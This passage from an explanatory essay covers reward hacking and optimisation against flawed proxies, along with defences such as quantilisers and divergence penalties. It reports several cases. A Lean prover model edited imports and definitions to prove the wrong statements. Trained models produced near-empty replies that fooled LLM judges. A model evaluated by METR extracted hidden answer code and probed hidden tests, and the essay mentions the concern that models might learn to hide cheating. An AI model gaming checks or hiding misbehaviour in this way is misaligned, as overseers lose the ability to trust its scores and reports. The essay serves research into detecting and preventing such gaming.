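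A conservative score can work where exact calculation is impractical. In a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor, researchers divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey. This showed that AlphaEvolve's best sofa had a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84.

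### From a close approximation to an exact solution

Sometimes a tolerance is harmless because a separate proof shows that an exact solution exists. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Because the search used rounded numbers, it could often only make the total overlap tiny, not zero. If the overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results could show that an exact arrangement existed.

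Interval arithmetic can provide such a proof. To prove that x² = 2 has a solution, for example, it is enough to show that x² − 2 is certainly negative at 1.4142 and positive at 1.4143. Since the function is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. No such argument works for x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0, even though x = 0 passes a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

Georgiev and colleagues have not yet done this for all their results. They report new *spherical designs*, which are sets of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. They accepted sets with an error below 10⁻⁸, some of which would improve on the literature. They describe these sets as high-precision candidates and leave certifying exact solutions nearby to future work, for example with the interval-arithmetic library Arb.

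### Loopholes around a formal proof

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid rounding and tolerances because they check each logical step exactly. But a program that uses Lean to award points may still accept a proof of the wrong statement. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes this in a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The scoring program checked that Lean accepted the file and that the definition of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could still edit the surrounding file, including its imports and helper definitions, and such edits can change what a theorem means without altering its text. For example, if a file redefines "less than", a false inequality may become easy to prove.

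The model learned to exploit these loopholes, so its score overstated its ability to prove theorems. The developers wrote a parser that breaks each file into its logical components and looks for forbidden ones. They then went back to step 80 and resumed training with the repaired score. They report that this effectively suppressed the cheating.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also uses Lean as a source of reward. Its checking server reports whether a proof compiles and whether it contains "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. The paper argues for additional audits at the level of Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks completed proofs. A kernel audit can catch a proof that the surrounding software wrongly accepted, but someone still has to check that the theorem in the file is the intended one.

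## Reinforcement learning that exploits simulators, opponents and reward models

Most of the optimisers discussed so far chose one thing at a time, such as a production plan, a set of graphs or a proof. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent makes a long series of choices. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy to raise the total reward over an *episode*, such as one game. Rare exceptions are more dangerous here, because the agent can steer towards an exceptional state over many steps and then stay there.

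### Twenty moves to a faulty state

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each of the first 20 moves is a choice between left and right that gives no reward. One sequence of 20 moves leads to an *absorbing* state, which the agent can never leave. A fault there gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, although the true reward is 0. After any other sequence, ordinary play gives a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.1 per step each, or 98 each in total.

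A policy that moves at random reaches the faulty state with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in 1.05 million. When it does, the proxy overstates the true total by 980, so the proxy's average error under this policy is about 0.001 per episode. Someone who ran a million random episodes would have a 39% chance of seeing no error. But the policy that maximises the proxy makes all 20 moves needed to reach that state. It collects 980 in proxy reward and no true reward, so its regret is 98.

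This policy makes each correct move only twice as likely as the random policy does, but over 20 moves the density ratios multiply to 2²⁰. Smaller changes also add up quickly:

| Chance of the correct choice at each move | Chance of reaching the faulty state | Average proxy total | Average true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 108.2 | 96.9 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 205.2 | 86.1 |
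| 0.99 | 82% | 819.4 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 100% | 980 | 0 |

A cap on the density ratio at each step is therefore much weaker than a cap on the ratio for the whole episode. Even a limit of 1.01 per step allows a particular episode of 1,000 steps to become about 21,000 times more likely.

The harm also depends on how long the agent can stay in the faulty state. If the state gave its reward of 1 only once and ordinary play then resumed, the agent would still go there, but the regret would be just 0.1. But the state is absorbing, so the optimal policy spends 98% of its time there, while the random policy spends about one step in a million.

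A planner with access to the rules can find the sequence by working backwards. After 19 correct moves, the right choice is worth 980 and the wrong one 98, so the position before that choice is worth 980, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. An agent that learns by trial and error has a harder task, because the first 20 moves earn no reward and so give it no sign of which moves are correct. If it moves at random, it needs about a million episodes on average to reach the faulty state for the first time. If the proxy gave a small reward for each correct move, the agent could learn the sequence one move at a time, perhaps within a few dozen episodes.

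If each move were a real number and only one exact value worked, a random policy would have probability zero of reaching the faulty state, and so would any policy that adds continuous random noise to its actions. A planner that read the exact values from the rules could still reach it.

### Flaws in a learned simulator

Practice in the real world can be slow, so developers often train agents in a simulator, which may itself be a neural network. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent in a neural network's simulation of a scenario from the video game Doom, where monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player dodges them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

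A network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. Moving this way also made partly formed fireballs disappear. The real game does not have this flaw. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an agent trained this way tends to visit states unlike those in the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal state, which made flaws easier to find.

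To make flaws harder to exploit, they adjusted the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks the next image from those it considers possible. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
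| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

In the top row, where the temperature was 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have survived, so the agent did not have to find a rare flaw. It also had no reason to learn to dodge, which explains why it did no better than random play in the real game. The disappearing fireballs are the better example of a rare exception, because the agent had to move in a particular way to cause them.

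Someone who chose the temperature by the simulator's scores would have picked 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only by testing in the real game, where scores varied widely (standard deviation 556). For harder tasks, they suggest running the trained agent in the real environment, adding the resulting observations to the data, retraining the simulator and repeating, so that the data include the states the agent seeks out.

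### Actions that nobody has tried

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent cannot test its policy and must learn from a fixed record of what others did, such as hospital records. The record shows how well common actions worked, but a neural network also estimates the value of actions that nobody tried, and these estimates may be little better than guesses.

Many algorithms set the value of a state to the highest estimated value of any action available there, so they select the largest overestimate and use it to calculate the values of earlier states. An agent that could try the overrated action would get a poor result and lower its estimate, but one that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot test the action, so the error remains.

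Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in an episode, each between ten actions. One action has been tried before and gives a reward of 1. The other nine are untried and give 0, but their estimated rewards have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. At each choice, there is a 79% chance that at least one untried action looks better than the tried one. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, its predicted total reward averages 30.9, but its actual total averages 4.2. Always picking the tried action would give 20.

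The usual fix is *pessimism*, which lowers an estimate according to how uncertain it is. If the agent subtracts 2 from the estimate of every untried action, the chance that it prefers one of them falls to 1.2% per choice, and its average total rises to 19.8.

In general, suppose the estimate P(x) for each option x differs from the true value V(x) by at most u(x), and the agent picks the option c with the highest value of P(x) − u(x). For every option x,

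V(c) ≥ P(c) − u(c) ≥ P(x) − u(x) ≥ V(x) − 2u(x).

Writing V* for the best true value, this gives

regret ≤ inf { [V* − V(x)] + 2u(x) }.

The earlier bound of Buckman and colleagues includes the largest overestimate across all options. Pessimism removes that term, so the regret is small as long as at least one good option is well documented. The agent's errors about the other options no longer matter, provided the uncertainty estimate u(x) is large enough to cover them. That condition can fail because a network's estimate of its own uncertainty may also be wrong on unfamiliar actions.

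Pessimism also makes an agent miss real opportunities. If one of the untried actions had a true reward of 2, the agent that subtracts 2 would choose it only about 16% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies pessimism to selecting replies from a language model and proves that its method, unlike plain best-of-n, does not get worse as more replies are sampled.

### An opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

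In a two-player game, the opponent helps determine which states a policy encounters, so a policy can look reliable against ordinary opponents and fail against one that searches for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and with enough search it was far stronger than any human.

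The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player. During training it could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not read the network's weights.

An untrained adversary would almost always lose to KataGo, so it would learn little from wins and losses alone. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. They also had it predict other features of each game, such as who would own each point on the board, so that it could learn from games it lost.

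The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo was given a simple rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the version with this rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training budget. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo usually rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the passing rule:

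| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. More search helps it, but searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Because the last row covers only 50 games, the true win rate there could be from about 58% to 84%.

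The adversary beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly. It isn't good at Go in general, since human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

Self-play can leave such a weakness in place, even though it rewards each copy for exploiting the other's mistakes. In idealised forms, self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real self-play reaches only a tiny fraction of them, so it tends to correct only the weaknesses that are easy to discover. The ring positions were probably rare because training gave KataGo little incentive to play the odd-looking moves that lead to them against a copy of itself.

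Some direct evidence supports this explanation. After KataGo's developers made ring positions the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games, the original adversary's win rate against newer versions fell close to zero, although further training let the adversary win again. KataGo had also been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

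### How optimisation wears out a reward model

A language model usually trains without an opponent, but its training may still exploit errors in a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the first careful measurements of this. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

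The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept increasing. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with the quantity d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d).

α reflects how strongly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the gains wear off. Both depend on the proxy model and the optimisation method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

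For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 148 draws and return to its starting value at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising KL divergence affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early.

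Noise causes some of the shortfall. But independent normal noise only slows the rise in the gold score, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's normal case, so it cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

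The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it is also the main limitation. It is itself a reward model, so the results don't measure how its judgements differ from what people want.

### Rare exceptions and errors across the board

A reward model's preference for long answers is easier to detect than the faulty state at the end of the twenty moves. If a model overrates length, a comparison of its scores with human ratings on a few hundred ordinary replies will probably reveal the pattern, but that comparison would almost certainly miss an exception that occurs once in a million replies.

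The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates exploiting surface features, such as length and flattery, from exploiting an evaluator's blind spots. It argues that strong optimisation pushes models into regions with few training examples, where surface features can dominate the score.

Broad errors and rare exceptions have different effects as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus a bonus for some irrelevant feature, and that the true value and the bonus are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then spurious, however many draws the optimiser compares, as in the earlier example of three noisy estimates. The other half is real, so comparing more draws still improves the choice on average, even though the score overstates the improvement.

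By contrast, a top-scoring exception with probability one in a million hardly ever affects a small best-of-n search, but almost always determines the result of one with ten million draws. A designer would therefore notice a broad error early, but might see no sign of a rare exception until optimisation was very strong.

A broad error can still cause a reversal if it grows outside the familiar range, as in Gao and colleagues' example of length. Their curves show the average gold score, so a fall could come from many slightly worse replies or a few terrible ones. Finding out which would require reading the replies or looking at the distribution of gold scores.

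### Judges that accept empty answers

For some tasks, developers now use a general language model as a judge. It compares each answer with a correct reference answer and returns yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model being trained stopped solving problems and instead produced replies of fewer than 30 tokens, made up of stock opening phrases with no working or answer. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept marking them as correct.

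Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such near-empty replies, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges wrongly accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
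| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models. Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal the problem, because few real answers are nearly empty. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of the failure. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted any of the ten replies, none of which had appeared in the new examples. The smaller one agreed with human graders as well as before. But all ten replies resembled the failures already known, so the test does not show how the repaired judges would handle a different kind of exception.

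### Which flaw training will find first

A judge may have many flaws, and training will not exploit all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which comes first by multiplying how often the untrained model produces a type of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, this gives the *exposure*:

exposure = 256 × (chance of producing the answer) × (chance that the judge accepts it).

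For example, an answer that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. An answer that the model gives 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The first is likely to dominate the model's answers sooner, although the judge is more likely to accept the second when the model gives it.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 14 types of empty answer and seven judges. Before any intervention, the model gave empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 replies, and no exploitation occurred in three control runs of 300 steps each. They therefore added examples of empty answers to the model's earlier training, so that it gave each type between about 0.3% and 4% of the time.

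Exploitation then took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first type to spread was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it the one that the judge accepted most often. In six further runs with two types each, the type with the higher exposure again spread first every time. Exposure did not predict what happened afterwards. In several runs, the first type was later replaced by an answer that the judge accepted more often.

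A judge's average accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, but the more accurate one accepted certain empty answers far more often. On difficult problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

All 12 cases of exploitation involved difficult problems. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so an undeserved reward has more effect when honest attempts usually fail. If the judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a boost of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems, which gives a boost of about 1.9, and nearly two thirds on easy ones, which gives about 0.7.

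The control runs suggest that a judge can go unexploited for a while if the answers it wrongly accepts are rare. Even if the judge accepted every empty answer from the unaltered model, it would reward fewer than 0.03 per step. The types that took over had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards, and at 0.03 per step it would take about 7,800 steps to reach 234. Longer or larger training runs are not necessarily safe, since the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed happened without anyone planting the answers.

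### When cheating distorts the measurement

Exploitation also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

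The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success may overrate the model. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

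METR relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It was also somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour too. If later models appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

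## Restricting what the optimiser may choose

An optimiser can exploit a rare exception only by making it much more likely than it was under the reference distribution. A natural defence is to limit how far the optimiser may move from a distribution of choices that people already trust.

### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* starts with a trusted distribution over options, such as the plans that competent people would propose. It ranks these options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and it optimises harder as q gets smaller.

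*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's quantiliser as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. Its example of the problem is a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash.

Let c(x) be the harm that option x would do, which is never negative. The quantiliser discards the low-scoring options and multiplies the probability of the rest by 1/q. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier, and by the density-ratio argument used earlier,

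E_Q[c] = ∫ c(x) w(x) dR(x) ≤ (1/q) · E_R[c],

where R is the trusted distribution, Q is the quantiliser's distribution and w is the density ratio between them.

Suppose one in a million trusted trading plans would crash the market and do $10 billion of damage, while the rest would do none. A trusted plan then does $10,000 of damage on average. A quantiliser with q = 1% picks a crash plan at most once in 10,000 times, so it does at most $1 million of damage on average. If the crash plans have the highest scores, a maximiser picks one every time and does $10 billion of damage.

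The bound holds for every non-negative harm function c, so nobody needs to know c to use it. Capping the density ratio at 1/q is also the only way to get this guarantee. If a distribution gave some set of options more than 1/q times its trusted probability, a harm of 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere would break the bound. Among all distributions that respect the cap, the quantiliser has the highest average score, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the top-scoring options.

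Best-of-n with n = 1/q has the same cap as a quantiliser but gets a lower average score. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 100 draws averages 0.990, while a quantiliser with q = 1% averages 0.995. A practical version of the quantiliser draws 10,000 options and picks one at random from the 100 best. It satisfies the same cap because each draw that is an exception has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being picked.

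In the earlier example with a trap at x = 1, this quantiliser picks a number between 0.99 and 1 and hits the trap with probability zero. If the proxy instead has a spike one billionth wide, the quantiliser lands on the spike with probability one in ten million.

### Where the quantiliser's guarantee runs out

The bound only limits risk relative to the trusted distribution, so it gives little protection if that distribution is dangerous. If one in 50 plans drawn from the distribution is an exception and the exceptions score highest, a quantiliser with q = 1% picks an exception every time. Choosing the distribution is therefore a large part of the problem. Random sequences of actions are mostly useless, and plans copied from people include people's mistakes.

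Good plans must also be common enough in the trusted distribution. Suppose they have a probability of one in a thousand under that distribution, and the exceptions have a probability of one in a million. With q set to one in a thousand, the quantiliser can concentrate on the good plans while picking an exception at most 0.1% of the time. If the good plans were as rare as the exceptions, q would have to be about one in a million to concentrate on them, and the quantiliser could then pick an exception every time.

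The risk adds up over repeated decisions. If each decision has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 decisions can be almost 10%. It can be much higher if the decisions build on each other. In the earlier example where 20 correct moves lead to a faulty state, a quantiliser with q = 50% that ranked each move by the eventual proxy reward would be certain to reach the fault. Applying the quantiliser once to whole episodes, with the same q, would limit that chance to at most 1 in 524,288. But the agent would then have to commit to a complete plan that the trusted policy might have produced.

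The proof also assumes that an option's harm doesn't depend on how many others choose it. Selling a certain share may be harmless if one trader in a thousand does it, but ruinous if every copy of a popular trading program does.

### What a KL or chi-squared budget allows

Developers more often restrict an optimiser by limiting or penalising its divergence from the reference distribution. They usually use the KL divergence, the average of log w under the optimised distribution. Another option is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference distribution, which penalises large density ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

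Suppose the exception set E has reference probability μ, and the optimiser has a KL budget of κ. Let a be the probability that it picks an exception. If we record only whether each option is an exception, the KL divergence cannot increase, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. So

a log(a/μ) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − μ)) ≤ κ.

The terms a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) add up to at least −log 2, and −(1 − a) log(1 − μ) is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives

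a ≤ (κ + log 2) / log(1/μ).

For κ = 10 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 10.69/13.82, or 77%. It is nearly exact, since some distributions within this budget produce an exception 76% of the time.

For a chi-squared budget of C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

a ≤ μ + √(C μ(1 − μ)).

With C = 100 and μ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1%.

Part of this difference comes from the numbers chosen, because a KL budget of 10 and a chi-squared budget of 100 are not equally strict. For a fairer comparison, we set each limit so that it just permits a quantiliser with q = 1/101. That quantiliser has a maximum density ratio of 101, a chi-squared divergence of 100 and a KL divergence of log 101, or about 4.6. The table shows the highest probability of picking an exception under each limit. We calculated the KL figures from the full inequality above because the simplified bound is slightly too high.

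| Reference probability of an exception | Density ratio at most 101 | Chi-squared at most 100 | KL at most 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the KL budget, making one-in-a-million exceptions a thousand times rarer only reduces the highest probability the optimiser can give them from 38% to 25%. Reducing it to 1% would require exceptions with a reference probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. All three limits rule out exceptions whose reference probability is exactly zero, because a finite divergence of either kind requires absolute continuity.

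These are worst cases. An optimiser will spend its budget on exceptions only if they score well enough to be worth it.

### Limiting the states an agent visits

In reinforcement learning, developers usually measure the KL divergence between the new policy's actions and the old one's, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This average can be a poor guide to how much the agent's situation has changed. In the twenty-move example, the KL divergence between the policy that reaches the fault and the random policy is log 2, or 0.69, at each of the 20 moves, which averages only 0.014 per step over the 1,000-step episode. Yet the agent spends almost the whole episode in a state that the random policy hardly ever reaches, and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' state distributions is at least a million.

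*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan with showing that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposing to regularise the distribution of visited states instead. Laidlaw and colleagues favour the chi-squared divergence for this.

A short calculation shows why it helps. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states that the reference policy visits, and let r be their correlation, assumed positive. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times some other quantity Z, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence C can raise the average of Z by at most √C. So

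true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)C)] / r.

If r = 0.9 and C = 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.70. A proxy gain below 0.87 does not guarantee any true gain.

The weak point is that r must be the exact correlation, including the effect of exceptions that a sample would probably miss. Suppose the proxy is perfect except in one state visit in a million, where it is equally likely to be too high or too low by 1,000 standard deviations of the true reward. The exact correlation is about 0.71, but a sample of 1,000 visits will almost certainly give 1.

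### Large rewards at almost no KL cost

The KL bound limits how often an optimiser picks exceptions, but it doesn't limit the average score if exceptions can have arbitrarily high scores. Kwa and colleagues study a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

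They prove that if the scores under a reference distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are other distributions with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. These scores then add at least c to the average. If F(t) was their original probability, the KL cost is at most about

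(c/t) · log(1/F(t)).

For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴ adds about 150 to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.003. With a threshold of a billion, the same increase requires a KL divergence of about 0.000005. If scores instead exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, adding 100 to the average in this way would require a KL divergence of about 100, however high the threshold.

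Quantilisers and chi-squared penalties do better in this example. A quantiliser with q = 1% would have an average score of about 7. The change that had a KL divergence of 0.003 has a chi-squared divergence of ten billion. However, a chi-squared penalty also fails if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite. If scores exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, the same method could raise the average by more than 100 with an arbitrarily small chi-squared divergence.

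Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where each new token extends the text in a fixed way and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true utility has light tails but the proxy has heavy ones, a model can earn unlimited proxy reward while its true utility stays close to the original model's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The model could do far worse than the original if the replies with enormous scores were also enormously harmful, because the same calculation would then apply to the harm.

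### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues show in a second theorem that light tails give a better outcome. If X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty attains arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty weakens. The printed theorem omits independence, but the heading above it and the later discussion make clear that it is required.

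They give an example in which light tails are not enough. V has a standard normal distribution. The error X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is unbiased at every value of V. Extreme scores almost always come from options in this noisy range. As the selection threshold rises, the average V of the options above it approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because within the noisy range an option with a higher V needs a smaller error to pass. Their point still stands, since the average would grow without limit if the error were independent of V. If the noisy range were −3 to −1, the average would approach −1, which is worse than the average of 0 without selection.

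Errors in real reward models probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under strong optimisation, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested appeared to have light tails.

### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, with some doubt only about Starling's scores for random tokens.

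Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so the paper also used a directed search to find inputs that score highly on Starling. The best input scored 2.24, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model. The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.0257, but its printed calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The published figure would be correct if the chat model's average reward were −0.3329, so the paper may have dropped a minus sign. Either gain is tiny, and with the same KL divergence a developer could instead keep only the best one in 630,000 of the chat model's replies.

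These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The scores of a finite set of inputs also can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so the practical question is whether very large scores exist and how rare they are.

To test whether training would exploit a heavy tail, Kwa and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" slightly too often. Later its text was mostly that word, and its proxy reward passed a billion.

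Capping each reward would have prevented this, but a cap can introduce other errors. If the true objective is profit, a capped reward penalises a ruinous loss no more than a large one. Kwa and colleagues also note that training will not necessarily find the low-KL policies in their theorem, because other policies can score well too. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

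### Should an agent search over all plans?

The restrictions so far leave the agent with the goal of getting a high score. Some AI safety researchers object to that design because, if one part of a system proposes plans solely to get a high evaluation from another part, the proposer will look for plans that fool the evaluator. The evaluator must then be right about every plan the proposer could generate, including plans that nobody would propose in good faith. These researchers think no evaluator can meet that standard, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

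They argue that the standard is also unnecessary. A builder who wants a sound house may use an inspector's checklist to compare a few designs, but only a builder who just wants to pass the inspection has a reason to look for a flimsy design that would pass. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds could use its own estimates to compare a handful of plans. If it knew that its estimates were fallible, it would avoid searching for plans that exploit the errors, because those plans would not produce diamonds. On this view, designers should try to give agents the goal itself rather than asking them to maximise an evaluation over all plans.

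Critics reply that the optimiser's curse affects any agent that chooses between plans by estimating their value, whether or not it is looking for errors. People seldom compare more than a few plans, but they still fall for scams and destructive ideologies, some of which they reach while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would have far more opportunities to go wrong. Its estimates may also contain new errors when it moves from training to the real world.

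The defenders answer that coming across an error is very different from hunting for one. Suppose one plan in a million is a top-scoring exception. An agent that compares three plans has a three in a million chance of choosing an exception, while an exhaustive search over billions of plans is almost certain to choose one. But if the agent makes 1,000 such decisions a day, it should expect to choose an exception about once every 11 months. Considering fewer plans delays the error, and the length of the delay depends on how common exceptions are among the plans that the agent thinks of.

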